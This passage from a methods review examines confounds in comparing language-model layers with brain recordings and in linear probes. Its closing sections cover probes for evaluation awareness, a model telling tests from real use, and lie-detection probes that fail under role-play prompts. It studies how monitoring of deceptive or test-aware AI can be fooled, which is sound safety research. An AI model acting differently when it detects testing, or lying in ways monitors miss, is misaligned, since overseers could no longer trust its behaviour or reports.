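Variance partitioning does not solve the problem of unequal size either. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) addressed this by comparing a language model's meaning-related features with two random sets of its features, one with the same number of features and the other with the same total variance. If the random sets had predicted brain responses equally well, the meaning of the features would not have mattered.

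### Random labels and memorisation

A probe that can tell which word is present may simply memorise a label for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags in their data, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Letters" might always be an adverb and "late" always a proper noun. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The researchers trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same kind on the random ones, and took the difference:

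selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The experiments used ELMo, an older language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. On the first of these layers, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It gained 0.1 points on the real tags but was much better able to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy to 80.6% on the random tags but only to 97.2% on the real ones.

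Selectivity also changed which layer looked better:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain its higher accuracy. The untrained network is almost as accurate as layer 2 on the real tags, so layer 2's 96.6% is much less impressive than it seems.

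However, selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from grammar. The 71.2% is what a probe scores when it can only memorise, and a probe trained on real labels may memorise less. Pimentel and colleagues, who argued that a perfect probe would score the same at every layer, also object that the random task is unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for that task only memorises.

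*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the measure seems to fail. Its probe, which prompts the language model for the answer, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, contrary to the study's other evidence. The researchers traced the problem to the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The activations also contribute, because they identify the word.

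Random labels work best when they are designed to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when the researchers patched them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position does not explain these gains, but other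 confounds might.

### Holding word identity fixed

Selectivity measures how easily a probe could exploit word identity, but does not take word identity out of the comparison between layers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method that does. They train two probes. One receives the word's vector from the input layer, before any context, joined to its vector from the layer under study. The other receives the same input vector joined to a row of zeros. With B for the input vector and h for the layer's vector, the result is

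performance with [B, h] − performance with [B, 0]

Both probes have access to the word's identity, so any advantage the first has over the second must come from what the layer adds. This is the same subtraction used to calculate unique variance, with word identity as the competing set of features.

The more common approach scores the layer and the baseline separately and subtracts, which can hide what the layer adds. In an invented example, 90% of words have only one possible tag, and the other 10% have two equally likely ones. A baseline probe that uses only the word's identity gets 95% right. The layer has lost the word's identity but encodes the correct tag for every ambiguous word. A probe on the layer alone might get 40% right, so subtraction gives −55 points and the layer seems useless. A probe with both vectors gets 100% right, so conditional probing measures the 5 points the layer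 adds.

With fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the simple subtraction gave ELMo's layer 1 0.20 bits more usable information than the baseline, and layer 2 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20, so layer 1 still led, but by 0.01 bits instead of 0.04. Layer 2's higher selectivity therefore probably reflects poorer access to word identity, not better information about grammar.

The method also changed the layer profile for parts of speech in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Information about them had seemed to decline in the later layers, but Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available in the input layer declined, while the information that depends on context lasted much deeper. The profiles for names and sentiment kept their shape. A falling profile can thus come from the loss of a confound, and researchers can detect this only by controlling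 for it.

### Reconstructing a layer from known features

Conditional probing controls for one rival at a time and still does not show how much of a layer's activity a property accounts for. Shen and colleagues addressed both problems with what they call an encoding probe. It runs in the direction of a brain encoding model, with the layer in place of the brain. Ridge regression predicts the layer's activations from five sets of features:

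- 25 acoustic measurements, such as pitch
- the probability of each speech sound at that moment
- the speaker's identity
- syntax, including part of speech, grammatical role and the word's position in the utterance
- vocabulary, as a list of 100 numbers for each word that does not depend on context

For speech models, the researchers used about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of audiobooks and held out a fifth of the frames for testing. They scored the regression by its unexplained variance, 1 − R². They then removed one feature set, refitted the regression and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. That rise is the set's contribution beyond the others.

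The ordinary probe of the basic version of wav2vec2 scored 94.5% for the speaker and 70.3% for speech sounds. But removing the speaker's identity damaged the reconstruction less than removing either the acoustic measurements or the speech sounds. The speaker's identity accounts for little of the model's activity, even though it is easy to decode.

Further training changed this balance. In a version trained to transcribe speech, the speaker's identity contributed less, and speech sounds contributed more in the upper layers. In a version trained to identify speakers, the five sets together explained most of the variance in layers 9 to 12, but they explained almost none of it when the speaker's identity was left out.

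A probe for syntax might succeed only because it recognises words. Shen and colleagues tested this by removing either vocabulary or syntax from a regression. Removing vocabulary worsened the regression's predictions more than removing syntax did, both for BERT and for the two versions of wav2vec2 in this test. But removing syntax still worsened them somewhat when vocabulary stayed in, and the researchers conclude that these networks encode syntax beyond what vocabulary explains.

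That conclusion depends heavily on how well the features represent their categories. The syntax set includes the word's position and the length of the utterance, and BERT's input vectors mark position explicitly, so position alone could account for part of the "syntax" contribution. The vocabulary set also represents word identity imperfectly. A linear classifier recovered only 62.8% of part-of-speech tags from its 100 numbers, so the syntax set may add information about individual words that the vocabulary set represents poorly.

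The researchers tested two other rival explanations. Removing a set leaves the regression with fewer inputs, so they tried shuffling the set's values instead and got nearly the same results. The size of a set mattered much more. When they compressed vocabulary from 100 numbers to 25, it kept only about 57% of its contribution, so the ranking of vocabulary above syntax is uncertain. Size can't explain the speaker set's small contribution in the same way, because that set has a column for every speaker, far more than the 25 acoustic measurements.

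Shen and colleagues state that their method "remains observational rather than interventional". It can show that speech sounds account for part of a layer's activity that the other sets do not, but it cannot show that the layer computes those sounds or that later layers use them.

### Matching a pattern across brain regions

Brain scores raise a different problem, since a layer may predict one region well only because it predicts every region well. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in vision. They compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips.

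Ordinary scores barely separated the best models. For most regions, several models with very different designs had average scores within the 95% confidence interval of the top model. These intervals are fairly wide because there were only ten people, which makes the models look more alike. With regression, the best models also predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did, so there was little room left for the score to distinguish them.

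The researchers then took the layer that best predicted a region, such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and measured how well it predicted all the other visual regions. This list of scores is the layer's alignment pattern. They made the same kind of list using one person's V1 to predict other people's regions, and correlated the two lists. Patterns from different people agreed closely with each other. Every model's patterns agreed less closely with the human ones, and the V-JEPA video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, had low pattern similarity for most regions.

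Höfling and colleagues reason that a good model of V1 should not predict higher visual areas equally well, since those areas respond to more complex features. They conclude that a high score may be enough to make a model useful for prediction, but that calling it a model of the brain's computation needs stronger evidence. This directly weakens the inference from a best-predicting layer to a stage of processing, but it does less damage to the claim that a property is available in a layer. A layer might contain both V1-like features and more complex ones, and regression would use whichever predicted each region.

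### A test that no language model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined several such controls into one test. It covered six small language models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and three main sets of recordings, two from inside the skull and one from MEG. A result had to pass four gates:

- The model's activations predict held-out brain activity better than a baseline of nuisance features and better than the best of several controls, such as random features or activations shifted in time.
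- Their pattern of scores across brain locations resembles the brain's own pattern more than any control's does.
- Removing one kind of information, such as how unexpected a word is, harms prediction of the matching brain responses more than of others.
- The score reaches a set fraction of the similarity between brain recordings.

A result also had to replicate across recordings. Jia scores each requirement as 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so failing one requirement rejects a result. None of the 146 final results met any of the four requirements.

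Requiring the real activations to beat the best control is a strict test. If they and the eight controls were all equally good, the real activations would come first only one time in nine. When Jia used the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of 414 prediction comparisons and 435 of 2,304 pattern comparisons passed their gates, but still no result passed all four. One control swaps the labels of the model's layers. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so the wrong layer could predict the brain nearly as well as the right one even if the model's match were real. This control therefore suits a claim about a particular layer better than a claim about the whole model, but dropping it alone did not allow any comparison to pass. Jia also acknowledges that the controls can absorb real language-related signal.

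The models hardly predicted the recordings in the first place, so strictness is probably not the main reason for the failures. Only 35 of 138 correlations between predicted and recorded activity were above zero, whereas chance alone should put roughly half above zero. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether controls would explain away the scores in studies where prediction clearly works.

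It is also unclear whether the test could detect a realistic signal. A simulated signal passed all four gates, but its prediction score was 0.99, far above anything in real recordings. Jia also tested real brain recordings in place of the model at the pattern and reliability gates. In one of the two intracranial datasets, repeated recordings passed in all nine summary comparisons. In the other, recordings from different people passed in none, so a model that resembled a listener as closely as another listener does would have failed there too. However, a separate check detected a weak response to loudness in the MEG data, with a correlation of 0.027, so the analysis can detect some small effects.

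The 146 results provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Of these, 134 come from the MEG dataset. After the data quality and matching requirements were applied, each dataset supplied only one independent unit for its average model result, so variation between listeners can't be estimated. All 2,304 pattern comparisons came from the MEG dataset, where only one run met the requirements. The gates are also not independent, because all 4,320 comparisons at the removal gate failed as a result of no result having passed the prediction gate.

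A more informative trial would use recordings in which ordinary prediction succeeds for most listeners, such as the EEG that Anderson and colleagues analysed. Researchers could then apply the same gates to one listener's EEG in place of the model. If the EEG also failed, the gates would be too strict for EEG. If it passed and the model did not, the model's failure would be much more meaningful.

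## Whether layer profiles survive a change in the analysis

If the best-predicting layer marks a stage of processing, the layer profile should keep its shape when researchers change a technical detail of the analysis. The profile may well shift with the data and the method if a score shows only what one regression can read out. In the EEG comparison of audio language models, the best layer often depended on the similarity measure, which is a reason to doubt that it marks a stage of processing. Research on language models and fMRI offers a cleaner test because only the choice of held-out data changes, while the network, the recordings and the regression stay the same.

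### The same recordings, split in two ways

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used in an influential 2021 comparison of 43 language models. GPT2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, performed best in that comparison. In one dataset, it explained all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings.

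The reanalysis concentrated on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages one sentence at a time. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap, and the dataset has one scan per sentence. In one experiment nine people read 96 passages of four sentences, and in another six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences.

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test data regardless of which passage they come from. A regression could therefore be trained on the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the second. Feghhi and colleagues compared shuffled splits with contiguous splits, which hold out whole passages.

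Switching from shuffled to contiguous splits inverted GPT2-XL's layer profile. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers predicted the scans best and the middle layers worst, but with contiguous splits the middle layers were best. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two profiles was −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second.

### How neighbouring scans give away the answer

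The reversal comes from temporal autocorrelation, the tendency of a signal to resemble itself a short time earlier or later. Brain activity a few seconds apart tends to be similar, partly because of the text and partly because of other factors, such as the reader's level of attention. If the test scan lies between two training scans, a regression can predict it fairly well by producing values close to those of its neighbours.

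A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that neighbouring scans have a correlation of ρ and that scans two steps apart have a correlation of ρ². The best linear prediction of a scan from the ones just before and after it then explains this share of its variance:

2ρ² / (1 + ρ²)

If ρ is 0.2, the share is 0.08 / 1.04, or about 7.7%. With contiguous splits, the best layers of GPT2-XL explained 3.2% of the variance in the first experiment and 3.7% in the second. Even weak autocorrelation could therefore contribute more to a score than the best layers of GPT2-XL explain in new passages.

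The regression does not receive the neighbouring scans as inputs, but a layer's activations can provide similar information if the layer represents sentences from the same passage similarly and sentences from different passages differently. If the training scans from a passage were above average, the regression can then predict an above-average response to a held-out sentence from that passage.

Layers can differ in how clearly they identify the passage, and this alone can reverse a profile. Suppose a middle layer explains 3% of the variance through information about language and another 2% by identifying the passage, while a late layer explains 2% and 4%. With shuffled splits, the late layer explains more, 6% against 5%. Identifying the passage doesn't help with contiguous splits, so there the middle layer explains more, 3% against 2%. Feghhi and colleagues did not establish why the outer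 layers of GPT2-XL gained more from shuffling.

### A feature set with no words in it

To measure how far this shortcut alone could go, the researchers built a feature set from nothing but the order of the sentences and the boundaries between passages. They called it the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model, or OASM. It has one column for every sentence in the dataset. A sentence gets its largest value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of nearby sentences from the same passage, and zero everywhere else. For two passages of three sentences, with invented values, the features look like this:

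| Sentence | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose a voxel responded strongly to A1 and A3, and A2 is in the test data. The regression gives positive weights to the first three columns, so it predicts a strong response to A2 too. If the test data contain all of passage A, those columns are zero in every training row, so the regression learns nothing about them and can only predict the average.

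With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Each percentage is the variance that both models explained, estimated by variance partitioning, divided by the total variance GPT2-XL explained.

The shared part may still have something to do with language. Sentences in a passage are about the same thing, so some of the similarity between neighbouring scans probably reflects their content. With shuffled splits, though, a researcher can't separate that similarity from signal drifts that would have occurred whatever the person was reading.

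### Why an untrained network predicts brain activity

Schrimpf and colleagues found surprisingly high scores for untrained transformers and suggested that the architecture itself might make a network's computations more like the brain's. Feghhi and colleagues explained the scores more simply, by the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage.

A regression can recover a sentence's length from the activations of an untrained GPT2-XL, whose weights are random. The inputs to the first MLP are scattered around zero. The MLP's activation function, GELU, shrinks negative numbers almost to zero but leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so its outputs have a positive average. The researchers represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of all its words and word-pieces, so longer sentences tend to have larger totals. If each vector contributes an average of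 0.1, a sentence of 10 pieces adds up to 1 and a sentence of 20 to 2.

GPT2-XL adds a vector to each token's embedding according to the token's position in the input. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but the 30th token gets the same vector in every passage. Sentences at similar positions in their passages therefore end up with similar activations.

With contiguous splits, a regression on length and position alone scored higher than any combination that included the untrained network. The two features accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network predicted in the first experiment and 100% in the second. After correction for multiple tests, adding the network did not significantly improve prediction in any voxel.

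An untrained network still has a best layer. Across ten sets of random weights, the best layer in the first experiment was the input layer six times, layer 1 three times and layer 19 once. In the second experiment, it was always layer 1, 2 or 5. A study that used only the weights that peaked at layer 19, and reported only the peak, could have wrongly attributed a stage of language processing to that layer.

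The trained network does predict more than length and position, but most of the remainder needs little context. Feghhi and colleagues added the features step by step and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance each set accounted for:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
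| Plus the sense of each word in its context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

This comparison used GPT2-XL's best layer, which was layer 21 in the first experiment and layer 16 in the second, so it does not show whether the middle layers would still predict better than the others once the simple features were accounted for. A profile of how much accuracy each layer adds beyond those features would be more informative about processing than the profile of total scores.

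### Three datasets and 45 language models

The same group extended the work in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2026 as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). In the published version, they tested 45 models on all three datasets. They also varied how they summarised a stretch of text that spans several word-pieces, using the last piece's vector, the average of the vectors, or their sum.

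For GPT2-XL, these are the correlations between the layer profile with shuffled splits and the one with contiguous splits:

| Recordings | Last piece | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| ECoG, reading single sentences | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

The profile reversed in the passage data, whichever way the researchers summarised the text. In the ECoG data it kept its general shape, but the best layers shifted from late-middle to early-middle. Shuffling may distort the ECoG results less because ECoG signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI signals.

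The story data are weaker evidence because their scores are so close to zero that noise alone can change the shape of a layer profile. In the 2024 analysis, GPT2-XL predicted these data no better than chance with contiguous splits. In the later analysis, it beat OASM across the five listeners, but OASM's score is zero by construction when the splits are contiguous.

The choice of split also changed conclusions about whole models. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that models that predict the next word better also predict the brain better. With contiguous splits, that correlation disappeared among models that use context, and was significant only if the comparison included two older models that give each word one fixed vector. In every dataset, position and the number of words per scan accounted for over 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL predicted, which confirms the earlier result.

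Position may be more than a confound, however. In the ECoG recordings, activity rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected the data linked this rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict the same rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether position predicts these responses because the brain tracks position or because meaning accumulates along with it.

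### How many studies the error affects

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. But among 28 studies that predicted responses to language in other datasets, only one shuffled its data. The problem occurs mostly in research that reused the recordings and methods of the 2021 comparison.

Nastase (2025) made this point in a public review of the preprint (*Open reviews*). Nastase, who studies the brain's responses to natural stories, thought the criticism of shuffled splits was plainly correct but worried that readers would take it as a criticism of all encoding models. The review lists many studies by several groups that held out contiguous stretches of data or entirely new stories, including Nastase's own. Nastase calls the list a biased selection of familiar work.

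The review also questions how far the results for simple features apply elsewhere. The three datasets have ten, five and five participants, and two of them use short, isolated pieces of text, which give a language model little context to benefit from. The analysis also covered only areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. An area that responds strongly to every sentence may pass that test without distinguishing between them, which would favour simple features.

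The published article addresses several of these points by restricting its conclusions to the three datasets, naming the choice of brain areas as a limitation, and stating that many studies avoid the errors. The preprint's abstract had attributed the interesting connections between language models and brains in these data largely to fragile methods and confounds. The published article's milder wording fits the evidence better. The reversal shows that a layer profile can depend on how the data are split, but it gives no reason to reject a profile from a study that held out whole stories.

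Continuous EEG needs the same precaution, because splitting the recording sample by sample would leak a lot of information from the test data into the training data. There is a similar risk with probes when the training and test sentences come from the same documents.

### Three languages, with whole runs held out

A layer profile can be uninformative even when the training and test data are split correctly. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed fMRI recordings of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The recordings consist of nine runs of roughly ten minutes each. Citing the warning by Feghhi and colleagues, the researchers trained each regression on eight runs and tested it on the ninth.

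The main network was mBERT, a 12-layer version of BERT trained on many languages. The researchers tested every pair of layers for a difference in brain scores in each of 416 regions. Most pairs did not differ significantly in most regions. In Mandarin, layers 5 and 6 differed from layers 10 to 12 in a small group of regions, but this pattern did not appear in the other languages.

Two language models that read only from left to right gave similar results in English. In GPT-2, 61 of the 66 pairs of layers did not differ in any region, and the other five each differed in one. In Mistral, a larger model with 32 layers, about a quarter of the pairs differed in at least one region. Layers 1 and 14 differed the most, in 58 regions (13.9%).

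In mBERT, the similarity between two layers' activations fell steadily with the distance between them, so similar activations do not explain why the layers scored alike. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that the scores depend on information about words that persists from layer to layer while other content changes, as the residual stream would allow.

However, a test that finds no difference does not show that two layers are equal. The scores were very low, with an average of 0.014 for layer 12 in English, and the tests were corrected for 416 regions. mBERT's input layer, which has no context, scored slightly higher than layer 12 on average, at 0.016, but no single region showed a significant difference. An analysis that pooled all regions did find one, although it may overstate the significance because signals in different regions are correlated. In a regression that combined the two layers,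 layer 12 made a unique contribution in 46 regions and the input layer in none, so layers with almost the same score can differ in what they predict.

The researchers also mapped the best layer for each region and found no orderly progression from areas that process sound to areas that combine information over longer periods. Early layers predicted responses best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English, and in the occipital lobe, which mainly processes vision, for French.

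They used a bootstrap to check how stable these best layers were. They drew a group at random from the original listeners, allowing the same person to appear more than once, found each region's best layer again, and repeated this 5,000 times. The best layer from the bootstrap matched the original one in 92.1% of regions in English, 88.5% in Mandarin and 91.3% in French.

Yang, He and colleagues take this as evidence that the best layers are highly reproducible, but the figures support a weaker claim. The researchers appear to compare the original winner with the layer that won most often in the bootstrap. If layer 3 was the original winner for some region and won 30% of the draws, with no other layer above 20%, the region would count as agreeing even though 70% of the draws picked a different layer. The share of draws won by the leading layer would be a better measure of stability. The researchers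 calculated it and found that a region with a stable best layer in one language was no more likely to have one in another (correlations from 0.001 to 0.022). But this compares how consistently one layer wins in each region, not which layer wins, so the evidence against a shared order comes mainly from the maps.

Even the average profile is hard to interpret. The paper describes the scores as U-shaped across layers, which would put the middle layers lowest, but later describes the middle layers as performing better than the others.

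The study is evidence against a simple match between layer depth in a text model and the order of brain regions. It is weaker evidence against the order that Kell and colleagues and Tuckute and colleagues found, because their networks processed sound and their regions lay in and around the primary auditory cortex. The study also gave mBERT only one sentence of context at a time, about 15 words on average. Raugel and colleagues found an order in time that depended on context, so longer stretches of text might have revealed a progression here too.

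### Networks trained on protein sequences

If brain scores came only from simple confounds and flexible regression, a network trained on something other than language might score as well as a language model. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested this with three transformers trained to fill in masked amino acids in protein sequences, much as BERT is trained to fill in masked words. Parra fed them the sentences from the second passage experiment and used their activations to predict the scans of six people.

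The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. These are correlations divided by an estimated noise ceiling of 0.32, so the unadjusted values are about 0.01 and 0.07. To score well in this set-up, a network evidently has to have learned from text, because its architecture and training task are not enough.

This is evidence against the most dismissive reading of brain scores, but it is limited. The recordings are the ones in which shuffling did the most harm, and Parra reports fivefold cross-validation without saying whether sentences from one passage stayed in the same fold. A text model could identify a passage by its topic, while a protein model probably could not, so leakage would widen the gap between them. The protein models' vocabulary is also suited to amino acids, so they may hardly distinguish one English sentence from another. A network that had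 learned which words occur together, but nothing about sentences, would be a harder test.

Parra also removed the networks' information about word position, which lowered scores by up to 0.4. That fits the finding that position accounts for much of what language models predict in these data. But a network trained with position information works badly in general without it, which could also explain the drop.

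Parra's layer profiles differ from those found with contiguous splits. Scores in the left-to-right models, which included GPT2-XL, rose with depth, and in most of these models they peaked at the last layer. Feghhi and colleagues had found high scores in late layers only with shuffled splits. Leakage could explain Parra's late peaks, but the studies also used different brain areas and different ways of summarising sentences.

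In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) compared language models made to match brain activity poorly with similar models that matched it well. The poorly matched models did substantially worse on language tasks. This suggests that some of what brain scores measure matters for language, though it does not show which layer the useful information comes from.

### Whether the best-fitting network is the right one

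Even when the data are free of leakage and confounds, a flexible regression may rank the wrong candidate first. Researchers can check for this directly with a model-recovery test, in which they generate artificial data from a known network and see whether their usual analysis identifies it.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran such a test with 20 vision networks and human judgements of pictures. In the original experiment, people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers took each network's activations at its final representational layer and fitted a linear transformation that made similarities between pictures match people's choices as well as possible. The probability of choosing picture a is then

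p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

where S_bc is the similarity of the other two pictures and T controls how random the choices are. If S_bc is 2, the other two similarities are 1, and T is 1, the network picks a about 58% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T so that the artificial choices were as variable as those of real people.

They then generated choices from one network, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which one best predicted held-out choices about new pictures. They did this 30 times for each network and each amount of data. The analysis found the right network far more often than the 5% expected from guessing, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices.

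The errors were systematic. Some networks too often gave the best predictions of data that other networks had generated, and some regularly predicted their own data less well than another network did. Avitan and Golan trace this mainly to the fitted transformation, which changes the relations between pictures that distinguish the networks. The effective number of dimensions in a network's transformed activations also contributed. Flexible fitting raised predictive accuracy but made the networks harder to tell apart.

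This test concerned behaviour, vision and whole networks, so the 80% figure does not apply to layers and brain recordings. Layers may be harder to identify than networks, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and brain recordings are very noisy. But mistaking layer 7 for layer 8 would hardly affect a claim about stages of processing, though a larger error, such as layer 5 for layer 9, would.

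Earlier tests that Avitan and Golan review had mixed results. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that linear encoding models could not match corresponding layers, while CKA, which fits no weights, could. But they did not score the encoding models on held-out data, so overfitting may have caused the failure. Han and colleagues did hold out data, and regression identified most networks correctly, but their artificial recordings contained no noise.

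### What would settle the question

A recovery test would show how precisely a peak layer can be located. Researchers could start with the EEG that Anderson and colleagues recorded from people listening to one talker, and fit a separate encoding model to predict it from each layer of HuBERT. They would take the predictions from layer 5, add noise with the same strength and autocorrelation as the unexplained part of the real EEG, and treat the result as a new recording. Then they would fit models from all 12 layers to this recording and note which layer best predicts long contiguous stretches held out from the fitting. They would repeat this many times with each layer as the source, and measure how far the apparent peak typically lies from the true one.

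If recordings simulated from layer 5 were often best predicted by layer 9, we would not need differences in language, attention or filters to explain why the two EEG studies of HuBERT disagree. If the best-predicting layer was nearly always within one layer of the true one, the disagreement would be real and worth explaining. The test is feasible, since Schütt and colleagues used RSA without fitted weights to tell cortical areas apart in realistically noisy fMRI data.

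The real profile would also have to hold up on new data. Nastase suggests stricter tests than contiguous splits alone, such as predicting responses to a story left out of training, to words that never occurred in the training data, or in a different person. Researchers could recompute the whole profile under each test and report a range of plausible peaks instead of a single best layer. A peak that stayed within a narrow range would be a property of the network and the listeners. If only the contrast between the early and late halves of the network held up, claims about stages could be no more specific than that.

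## Which confounds carry over from brain data to language-model probes

Most of the problems that make brain scores hard to interpret also affect probes of language models. The exceptions are problems with measuring the brain, which probes avoid because a researcher can read a network's activations exactly. Exact activations make a layer profile more precise, but a layer's score can still reflect a property other than the one being tested.

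### Probes that detect format instead of the property

A layer can predict EEG by tracking loudness, the beginnings of words or their meaning, because these vary together in natural speech. Features can also vary together in labelled texts, especially if the texts for each label come from a different source. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a clear case in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' chats. These differ in layout as well as purpose, since many benchmark questions follow a fixed template with lettered options.

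Devbunova trained probes of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts of matched length, and then tested them on users' requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The probe at layer 24 misclassified 94.5% of these requests as tests and missed every example in a set of conversational test prompts. The error rate on the rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers reported, from layer 8 to layer 31, so the layer profile did not reveal the problem.

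When Devbunova added rewritten requests and conversational tests to the training data, so that layout no longer predicted the label, the error fell to 7.2%. This is good evidence that layout caused the earlier mistakes, but weaker evidence that the new probe detects purpose. Its training and test examples came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources, for instance from traces of the automatic rewriting.

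In some datasets the label and the source coincide completely. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They treated the benchmarks as tests of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is finding the best explanation). Probes on Qwen3-14B distinguished the three with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. The researchers then subtracted everything a regression could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation.

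That conclusion is too strong. All the deductive questions came from one benchmark, so labeling questions by source divides them the same way as labeling them by type of reasoning. Subtracting what the source predicts removes the average difference between the groups, whatever caused it. A linear probe would then fall to about chance even if the model represented each type of reasoning differently. These data therefore can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would need sources that each contain several types of reasoning.

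Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, still use control tasks with random labels to define decodability. These tasks measure how well a probe can memorise, so they would not reveal whether it relies on surface differences between two sets of items. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, therefore adds another control. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from those surface differences.

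Lie-detection probes have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered either as a normal assistant or in a role that made it assert falsehoods, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed a normal prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the role-play prompt, the AUROC of a probe that relies on the model's response to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

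Part of the problem was that many probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included cases where the model was instructed to give a false answer, and it scored 0.976 with the role-play prompt. Their tests do not cover every confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 with the role-play prompt.

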